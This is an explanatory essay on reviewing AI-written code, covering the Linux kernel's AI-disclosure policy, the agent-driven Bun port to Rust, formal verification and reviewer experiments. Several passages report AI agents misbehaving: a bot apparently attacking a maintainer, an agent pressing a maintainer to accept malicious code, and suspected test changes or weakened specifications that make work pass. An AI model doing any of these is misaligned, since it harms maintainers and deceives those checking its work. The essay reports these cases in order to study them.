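At the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025, senior developers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Torvalds doubted that enforcement would work. In January he argued that people who send "AI slop", meaning careless machine-generated work, would never label it, and that documentation is for people who act in good faith (Root.cz, *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře*, in Czech). He wanted the documentation to treat AI as just another tool.

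The version in Linux 7.0, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, had three main rules:

- An AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin.
- The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.
- The patch should have an "Assisted-by" tag that names the AI tool and the version of the model.

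A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers contributions in which a tool wrote a meaningful part of the content. Contributors should explain which parts a tool produced and how they tested the result. If a short series of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. They must also be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. Maintainers may also ask for extra testing or put tool-generated patches at the back of the queue.

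### The dispute over the tag

On July 1, 2026, Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, complained that the tag had turned the project's permanent history into "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and asked what anyone gained from knowing the exact model. Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for recording it. Developers could find the changes made with a particular model if a court ruled against that model on copyright grounds, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter. He counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the tagging rule or drop it.

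The next day Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, proposed removing the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, objected. In an exchange that Koolstra (2026) quotes, he responded to the complaint about poor compliance by saying, "Then let's move to get people to follow it". He didn't care which model people named, as long as he could tell that they had used one.

Brauner preferred to let each subsystem set its own rule. He argued that if the information is mainly useful during review, it does not belong in the permanent history. Pinchart (2026), another kernel developer, also saw little value in the tag but still wanted disclosure, for instance in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches. In late July, Corbet proposed a compromise that replaced the model's name with "LLM". He noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying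 patches. By August, Linux kernel documentation had the shorter form.

The compromise lasted about two months. On October 8, the 2026 Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the tag. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026), which relies largely on LWN's account, gives the figures behind the decision. Of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version, 1,884, or about 10%, had the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

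With compliance that low, a reviewer could infer very little from a missing tag. If half of all patches had some AI help, then out of every 100, 10 would have the tag, 40 would have had help but no tag, and 50 would have had no help. A reviewer who assumed the 90 untagged patches were written without AI would be wrong about 44% of them.

On October 9, Levin, who had written the policy, posted the patch to remove the tag. Pinchart objected to removing it without a replacement. He thought a policy tells people what the project expects even if some ignore it, and he feared contributors would now resist when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that he expects "people to understand what they are doing" and that, by the same logic, developers should give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove that they understand the machine.

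Kroah-Hartman also came to support removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. By early November the published policy no longer included the section on it. The companion guidelines still ask contributors to be open about their tools, which partly addresses Pinchart's concern. The tag was a poor way to decide which patches needed a closer look, though Pinchart was right that a rule can be useful without full compliance. Nobody disputed the ban on AI sign-offs or the submitter's duty to review.

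### What the policy secures

Every AI-written change now has a named person who is responsible for it. This is acceptance, one of the four acts called review. The policy also requires reading, since the submitter must review all of the AI's code, but nobody checks this. A name is only useful if it belongs to a real and honest person, which was not the case with xz.

Kernel maintainers expect contributors to be competent, but the project has no equivalent of NASA's training requirements, and anyone may submit a patch. Maintainers can test a contributor's understanding on the mailing list, for example by asking why the code takes a lock at one point and not another. This used to be quite a good test, but it is weaker now that a contributor can paste the question into a model and send back the answer. Corbet has heard of maintainers who have had this happen to them. Even a conscientious contributor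 may lack the right skills. Wheeler (2026), a security specialist at the Linux Foundation, expects many developers to review AI-written code without knowing how to look for vulnerabilities.

Experienced developers can get into the same position. In October, while investigating a bug, Torvalds used a language model to make sense of code he found too obscure to follow. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. The tests were better evidence than his own understanding, which depended partly on the tool he was supposed to be checking.

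The submitter's review also cannot replace an independent one. An engineer who has a model write code is that code's developer, for the same reasons as in aviation, so the policy requires developers to check their own work. For most contributions, the subsystem maintainer provides the independent check, because they have to accept the patch. But a maintainer can add their own patch to their own tree with a single sign-off, and the AI policy does not require anyone else to have read it. Some subsystems have stricter practices, and other people may read a patch posted to a public list anyway.

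Another of Torvalds's October experiments shows how much the policy allows. He published patches that speed up simultaneous reads of the same file, and said that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the description under his direction. In his own benchmark, reads rose from about 10 million to about 30 million per second, on a laptop with some security protections switched off. The patches were not in the main kernel in mid-October. If he reads all the code and signs it, he will have met the policy's requirements, even though a model did the only review he described.

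The kernel is also adding machine review. A bot called Sashiko comments on patches, and the developer Jakub Kicinski said in August that the project had secured a budget to use Meta's models for reviewing. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that several models examine each patch to filter out invented findings. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it would help less with a mistake that all the models miss, and the models cannot sign off on the result.

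The written policy also applies equally to every part of the kernel, from memory management to the driver for an old joystick. It has no criticality levels, although maintainers can demand more for changes to memory management.

### Projects that ban AI-written code

Other open-source projects have reached different conclusions, and their rules vary more than the word "ban" suggests.

| Project | May contributors submit AI-written code? | Conditions |
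|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a Linux distribution | No | Its council adopted the ban in 2024 |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Only with permission | The core developers must approve it in writing first |
| QEMU, which runs virtual computers | No, under the policy it adopted in 2025 | The project declines code it believes an AI generated |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Yes | A person must read it before asking others to review it |
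| systemd | Yes | The contributor must be able to explain it, and may not credit an AI as author |
| Kubernetes | Yes | The contributor must disclose AI help, but not in an "Assisted-by" line |
| Linux kernel | Yes | The submitter must review it and sign it off |

Gentoo's council gave copyright, quality and ethical concerns as its reasons. NetBSD treats code from a language model as "tainted", meaning that its legal origin is in doubt, and its rule was still in force in October, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The article also reports that System76, a US computer maker, has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop software. Debian debated the question in February and March without settling it (Brockmeier, 2026).

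QEMU's reasoning is the most direct challenge to the kernel's, because both projects use the Developer Certificate of Origin. QEMU's developers argued that the legal status of a model's output is unsettled, so a contributor cannot honestly certify a right to submit it. The kernel's rules let a contributor certify that right and bear the consequences. Wheeler's account of the technology supports QEMU on the facts. He writes that there is no practical way to trace generated code to its sources, and that a model asked where its code came from may give a false answer. The Linux Foundation tells contributors to confirm that they have permission for any copyrighted material in a tool's output, which is hard to do if they can't identify it. The kernel's developers are in effect accepting a legal risk that they regard as small but that will remain uncertain until courts decide more cases.

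The quality argument for a ban has weakened. Kroah-Hartman said in August that language models "are good enough now" at finding bugs, and people also write bad patches. A ban is no easier to enforce than the tag was, since careful contributors can hide their use of AI. Supporters of a ban can reply, as Pinchart did, that an honest majority will follow a clear rule and that the rule lets a maintainer refuse a doubtful patch without a long argument.

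LLVM adopted its "human in the loop" policy in January 2026, mainly to protect reviewers' time. Under the policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. Contributors must be able to answer questions about their work, and agents may not act in the project's public spaces without a person's approval. The policy also bars the use of AI for tasks set aside for beginners, which exist to teach people. It is close to the kernel's rule in substance but more explicit that contributors must read the code before anyone else has to.

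systemd goes further on understanding. Its policy, which Brauner introduced and Maiolino (2026) quotes, expects contributors to have done all the thinking and planning before they turn to a tool for the "grunt work". Those who can't show that they understand their code may lose the project's trust and then the right to contribute.

### The load on maintainers

All these rules depend on maintainers having time to apply them. In the 7.3 cycle, the kernel accepted roughly 300 changes a day, not counting those that maintainers rejected. Kroah-Hartman told the Prague summit to expect a flood of patches and bug reports for about 18 months, after which he thinks most of the bugs will be gone.

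Bad reports can take as long to read as good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports to the project were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. curl has since closed its program that paid for valid reports because of the slop, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool* (2026). Models have improved considerably since Stenberg's count, so the share of worthless reports may now be lower, but valid reports also take up maintainers' time.

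The current Linux kernel documentation is meant to shift some of this work back to the sender. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug must try to write a program that triggers it, and stop if the bug isn't real. Otherwise, it must write a fix, build and test it, and state plainly what it could not test. The assistant must never send anything itself. These are good instructions, but they only help if the tool reads them, and Corbet has said that language models seem to skip the kernel's documentation, as people do.

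Some agents already deal with maintainers directly. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) describes an AI bot that apparently attacked an open-source maintainer in public. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code and the maintainer had refused.

Torvalds wants maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools, and says it is time to make contributing harder for newcomers. This would save maintainers time immediately, and they could judge the work itself, which is more informative than a voluntary tag. But Linux 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors, and the kernel will need some of them as reviewers in ten years.

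## Tests and proofs in place of reading: Bun and seL4

If projects can't find enough reviewers, they could read less code and rely on tests or mathematical proofs instead. In May 2026, AI agents translated most of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, into another programming language. The engineer in charge read only part of the new code and relied on its tests in deciding to merge it. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, went much further than testing by proving that its code meets its specification.

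### The case for not reading code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, announced on July 23, 2026, that he reads none of the code his AI agents write, because reading it would keep him from benefiting from their speed. He relies instead on "extreme constraints", including unit tests and tests that describe the expected behavior in structured plain language. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the announcement in full.

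He also uses mutation testing, a stricter check than coverage. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests would have missed that mistake.

Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) reports that Martin compares his agents to a compiler, whose output he doesn't read either. The comparison is only partly right, because a request to a language model leaves much more of the program's behavior unspecified than source code does. Martin's tests specify some of that behavior, but only for the cases somebody thought to test.

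The best argument for his approach is the volume of code. The Bun agents added about a million lines in 11 days. A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour, 40 hours a week, would need about 84 weeks for that. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who started in 1981 and led teams on parts of Windows, agrees with Martin.

Seemann, a programmer and author, first asked how anyone could know that code is correct without reading it. He then dismissed this as a knee-jerk reaction, because people who read code have always missed mistakes. A process without human reading only has to do better than one with it, and he sees no inherent barrier to that. He does not claim that anyone has achieved it yet.

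His reservation is about liability. Even a very good process will let some defects through, and some, like those in the Therac-25, cause irreversible harm. A court cannot send a language model to prison, so Seemann expects the court to look for the person who signed off on the release. His earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), cites James Robert Liang, an engineer sentenced to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Liang took part in a deliberate fraud, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen after an honest mistake.

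Martin's method has changed since July. On August 19 he wrote that he "barely" looked at the code but that controlling the agents took a lot of hard work (Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). In October, Seemann wrote that Martin had "walked back on his harness use", meaning his use of the tools and checks around an agent. Seemann gives no details, and Martin could have given up part of the harness without going back to reading code. Martin's July announcement expresses his confidence but gives no defect counts. The Bun port is a better test of the idea because its developers published figures.

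### How agents ported Bun

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes the port in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He has an interest in the port's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5.

Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice, or forgetting to release it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that misuses memory, except in sections that the programmer marks "unsafe". Sumner wanted a Rust translation that behaved exactly like the original.

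1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over the results.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections.
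4. The agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors, which took around 12 hours according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six platforms.

The tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of Bun. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the test system wasn't skipping any tests, tried some commands himself, and merged the port on May 14. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

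The AI reviewers caught some serious mistakes. In one case, an agent wrote code that gave a block of memory to another library to release later, but Rust released it immediately. The library would have used the memory after its release and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewing agent saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

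Sumner still read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side and checking that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When he saw agents justifying workarounds with long comments, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He mostly corrected the process that produced the code and left individual corrections to the agents.

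Prisma, which sells database tools, found that the port behaved better than the stable release under the conditions its service needs, but said that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which confirmed that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version of Bun to its customers.

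### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one. He said his team had fixed them all, and he explained four in detail.

| What users saw | Cause |
|---|---|
| Automatic page reloading failed in some projects | A necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of release versions |
| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function stopped the program |
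| Large projects ran out of room for file names | A placeholder number cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272 |
| An extra "r" appeared after package names | The Rust code processed color markers after inserting the name instead of before |

Two AI reviewers and the full set of tests missed these mistakes. A human reader might well have noticed the placeholder, because a comment beside it described the number as a stand-in. The debugging check was harder to spot, since the Zig and Rust lines look almost the same.

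Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. But the count includes only regressions found by July, before the first stable release on August 20, according to the version 1.4 announcement from Bun (2026). Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues in September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixes in October. These totals cover all of Bun, including old bugs, so they do not show how many mistakes the port introduced.

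A lot of checking happened after the merge. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week later, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In June, Sumner merged a change to clear 2,327 leftover notes in the code. The change's description, *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026), says the backlog included "real small bugs" and finished work that nobody had verified. The team also began running Bun's parsers continuously on automatically generated input. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

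In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) made the most direct objection by asking why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out badly with Sumner, but the question is fair. The tests could compare the new version with the old one only where somebody had written a test, and the 19 regressions are evidence that they missed changes elsewhere. Kelley goes too far in calling the million lines "unreviewed", since Sumner read some of them and AI reviewers examined the rest.

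Techzine's Dutch article *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also claimed some tests had been changed so that the port would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them. A project that relies on tests instead of reading should at least have a person review every change to the tests, which is far less work than reading a million lines of code.

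The agents that ported Bun could compare every file with a working original, and the tests existed before they started. Most new software has neither advantage, and agents often write its tests too. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, introduces an article on this problem and calls automated testing with AI assistants "problematic". The port is good evidence that tests can replace most reading in a translation, but much weaker evidence for new features, which Bun is now adding with less human involvement. In August, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 open proposals for changes and quoted Sumner as saying that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

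### A bug that tests miss and a proof excludes

Tests check some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code, called the implementation, meets a written specification of what must be true of its result.

This five-line C function finds the midpoint between two whole numbers. Programs use functions like this one to search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it.

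```c
int middle(int low, int high)
{
    int sum = low + high;
    return sum / 2;
}
```

The specification could be: if 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then low ≤ result ≤ high.

A tester might check that 0 and 10 give 5, that 4 and 7 also give 5 because C rounds down here, and that 100 and 100 give 100. All three tests pass. Each one runs every line, and the function contains no decisions, so any one of them would give full coverage even by the measure used for level A aircraft software.

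But on most computers an `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 1,500,000,000, their sum of 3,000,000,000 doesn't fit. It typically wraps around to −1,294,967,296, and the function returns −647,483,648. A tester who tried very large numbers would find the bug, but someone attempting a proof has to find it, because the proof must show that the sum always fits.

The usual correction is to return `low + (high - low) / 2`. The proof is short. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, `high - low` is at least 0 and no larger than `high`, so it fits. Half of that difference is between 0 and the whole difference, so adding it to `low` gives a number between `low` and `high`, which also fits.

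In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library had contained this mistake for about nine years. A well-known textbook version by Jon Bentley had the same bug, even though Bentley had proved his program correct by hand. In the proof, he had in effect assumed that whole numbers could be as large as necessary.

The specification above also has a gap, because a function that always returns `low` satisfies it. A search using this function would still find the right entry, but in a list of a million entries it could take a million steps instead of about 20. A better specification would add that the result is equally far from both ends, or one position closer to the lower end. No proof tool would detect this gap, because the faulty function satisfies the weaker specification.

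### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that controls memory and keeps programs separate from each other. Researchers in Australia completed the proof of its C code in 2009. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof that people write with its help.

The researchers wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation must do and a detailed one that also describes how. They then proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows. The C code therefore meets the abstract specification for every possible input. The proof also rules out crashes and memory errors like Heartbleed in the C code, as long as its assumptions are true.

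Klein and colleagues gave these figures in their 2009 paper on the project.

| Part of the work | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | About 8,700 lines |
| Abstract specification | About 4,900 lines |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines |
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof, including new tools and methods | About 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 |

Testing and early use uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then uncovered another 144. This is the project's best evidence for proof over testing, because both were applied to the same code.

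The main objection to proof is the effort it takes. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and a later feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify again. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving all of Bun's original code would take nearly 700 person-years, and somebody would first have to write a specification for it. The comparison is rough, but it explains why so few programs have complete proofs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which tests AI models on proofs from large projects, lists seL4 among the successes of formal verification but still calls proof effort a bottleneck.

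The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the C code:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly. Later work removed this assumption for some processors by comparing the compiled program with the C code, as Nuclear Electric's engineers did at Sizewell B.
- About 600 lines of assembly code, which control the processor directly, are correct.
- The code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines in 2009, leaves it in the right state.
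- The processor and memory work as described. A particle that flips a bit, as in the explanation Airbus gave for the A320 recall, would break this assumption.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and other devices do not write to the kernel's memory on their own.

The original proof does not cover timing either. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long another program takes, even if the kernel blocks access to that program's memory.

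### Bugs in verified systems

Researchers have tested how much protection proofs provide in practice. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler that produced that version was probably wrong.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on valid programs and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unverified parts. It also found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's middle stages, which are verified. After CompCert's developers corrected the errors, the researchers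 tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified systems that each run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified parts of the system, such as the operating system or the network. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

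For example, a proof may assume that the operating system always delivers a complete message. If the system sometimes delivers only half a message, the verified code can fail even though the proof contains no mistake. Fonseca and colleagues found these bugs by reading code and testing, so both were still necessary even with a complete proof. But reviewers can use a proof to decide where to look, because it lists the assumptions and the code it leaves out.

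### Proof as a substitute for tests in aviation

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in December 2011, lets aviation software developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus engineers had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for A380 software.

A developer who uses DO-333 must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports that something is true when it might be false. The developer must also justify every assumption and check that the mathematical version of each requirement means the same as the original. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must show that the result also holds for the compiled program.

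When proof replaces testing, there are no test runs to measure code coverage from. The developer must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts. For the midpoint function, someone would have to notice that the first specification allows a function that always returns `low`.

Some tests on the real computer remain necessary under DO-333, since a proof about code cannot show that the hardware behaves as assumed.

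The tool that checks the proofs usually needs qualification. This suits language models better than most of DO-178C does, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust or qualify the model that wrote the proof. The model must not be able to change the requirements, though, or it could make the proof easier by weakening them.

### How well AI writes proofs

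If models can write proofs cheaply, the main objection to formal verification becomes much weaker. Vericoding, a large benchmark from September 2025, tested models on writing code with proofs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically. The rate was 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself.

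*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a method for having models take existing Dafny programs and add the statements the verifier needs. It includes a check that stops the model from changing the program to make the proof easier. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 86% of the proofs in the DafnyBench benchmark with this method and 70% without it. The model was already old, so current ones may do better.

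Most of these tasks are small. The programs in two earlier Dafny benchmarks average only 19 lines, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). A high score on such tasks is weak evidence about a program the size of Bun.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) used 500 reported problems from real Python projects. In one, Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, cut off part of some histograms. An AI agent wrote a specification requiring the chart's boundaries to fit tightly around all its points. Agents then wrote a version of the fix in Lean and proved that it met the specification. They did not verify the rest of Matplotlib. The fix used an existing function, so they wrote down the property they needed from it and tested whether the real function had that property.

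The researchers then gave the 500 problems to Claude Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved when the model received a correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| Problems solved without one | 85.0% |
| Problems solved when the model wrote its own specification | No improvement |
| The model's own specifications that passed an audit | 56% |
| Fixes that passed every test but failed for some other input | About a quarter |

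Of these results, the last is the strongest argument for proof, because the problems are real and the tests came from the projects themselves. But AI agents also wrote and audited the specifications the researchers used as the standard. The original tests and correct fixes, written by humans, gave the agents a lot of help they would not have with a new feature.

Most of the model's own specifications that failed the audit did so because they covered only part of the required behavior. The midpoint specification had the same weakness. A model that writes both a weak specification and a program to match it can produce a valid proof from which users learn very little.

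### Judging the specification and the assumptions

Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant in ordinary language. Somebody who knows both the notation and how the software will be used has to compare the two. A proof that the code met its specification would not have exposed the wrong requirement behind the 737 MAX crashes.

Reading a specification instead of the code doesn't always save much time. The abstract specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its C code, and it is written in Isabelle, which few programmers can read. But some of the most important properties are much shorter. The rule that one program cannot change another's memory without permission takes a sentence or two in English, and researchers later proved a precise version of it for seL4. A reviewer can concentrate on a few such properties and leave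 the rest to the proof.

Automated checks can help with this review. Ma and colleagues checked that the original faulty code failed to meet each new specification. They also made small changes to the correct code, as in mutation testing, and checked that the proof then failed. Both checks reveal specifications that are too weak but miss those that are precise and wrong.

The reviewer also needs to know what the proof assumes. If a specification applies only when `low` is both greater and less than `high`, any function meets it, because no such input exists. Proof languages also have commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof or skip part of a program. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in AI-written verified code, cites Dafny's documentation of these commands. A simple search can find them, and a project that accepts AI-written proofs should reject any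 that a person has not approved.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink (2026) keeps people in this role by combining AI help with human supervision. The supervision has to continue after the proof is finished. If a company moves the midpoint function to a processor with smaller integers, a competent person has to check whether the old assumptions still hold.

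## Experiments on human and machine reviewers

A second developer reviewed the code that caused Heartbleed and missed the mistake. One case cannot show how often reviewers miss mistakes, so researchers run experiments in which they plant mistakes and count how many reviewers find them.

### How many planted flaws people find

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations and asked for an ordinary code review, without mentioning security. Most participants were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

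Each person received one of two versions at random. One version put text from the user directly into a database query, so an attacker could add commands to it. This flaw, SQL injection, is a textbook example. The other version accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

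| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the ordinary review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

In the ordinary review, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection but only 21% found the unchecked quantity. Both flaws come from trusting unchecked user input. Reviewers probably found the SQL injection more often because they recognize it on sight, whereas they have to work out how someone could misuse a negative number. The missing length check behind Heartbleed was more like the unchecked quantity.

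Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether better instructions help reviewers. They had 150 reviewers examine a 160-line change that let users register for a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote unencrypted passwords to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
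|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

In the three groups given security instructions, 46% of reviewers found the log flaw and 62% found the MD5 flaw, compared with 3% and 21% of the other reviewers. The paper's main result, that reviewers given these instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is an odds ratio, and the share who found the MD5 flaw was only about three times as high.

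The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one that covered only relevant points. This is weak evidence against the checklists NASA requires, because the reviewers given checklists in the experiment already knew to look for security problems. A checklist might help more when the reviewer has no other direction.

A rule that requires review should therefore also specify what the reviewer must look for. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw expected "some separate security assessment" to cover it, which is a reasonable assumption if the company hasn't told reviewers otherwise.

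Both experiments used volunteers who had never seen the code before and had nothing at stake. A maintainer who knows the program might do better, or might do worse when tired and facing 30 waiting changes. The percentages are too low to support a rule that relies on one reader, though they are not failure rates for code review in general.

### Time, size and workload

Reviewers in the 2022 experiment who spent longer on the code were more likely to find the log flaw. Time made no significant difference for MD5, perhaps because a reviewer either knows that MD5 is broken or doesn't. It also made no significant difference in the 2021 experiment. Braz and colleagues did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, so the slower reviewers may simply have been more careful. Everyone also reviewed about the same amount of code, so neither experiment can show how the size of a change affects detection.

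*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where both size and volume grew. It followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
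|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 at the end. On these figures, people commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100. People did more reviewing in total, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew much faster, from 11 to about 99.

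The usual warning signs changed little. The share of changes that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

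The merge and revert figures are much weaker evidence that less human review did no harm. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so a more lenient process can keep it high. Reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. For more than two years, the code that caused Heartbleed would have counted as merged and not reverted. The number of reverts per developer also rose by about 40%, but other work rose faster and hid the increase. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

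The company was an unusually favorable place to use AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending. The study also cannot separate the effect of fewer human reviews from that of more AI reviews, because the two happened together.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most of the changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. For these changes, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, while the opposite was true for changes made without AI. Some of the closed changes may have been rejected, so the result does not show that all this code went into use unread.

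### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer is useful only if they catch faults the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults and their misses are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 faults the first missed, leaving four.

Now suppose that their misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

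0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

The second reviewer catches only eight of the 20 faults that got past the first, so 12 remain instead of four. An independent reviewer who misses 60% of faults would also leave 12, since 0.2 × 0.6 is 0.12. A mediocre but independent reviewer can therefore be as useful as a good one who tends to miss the same faults as the first.

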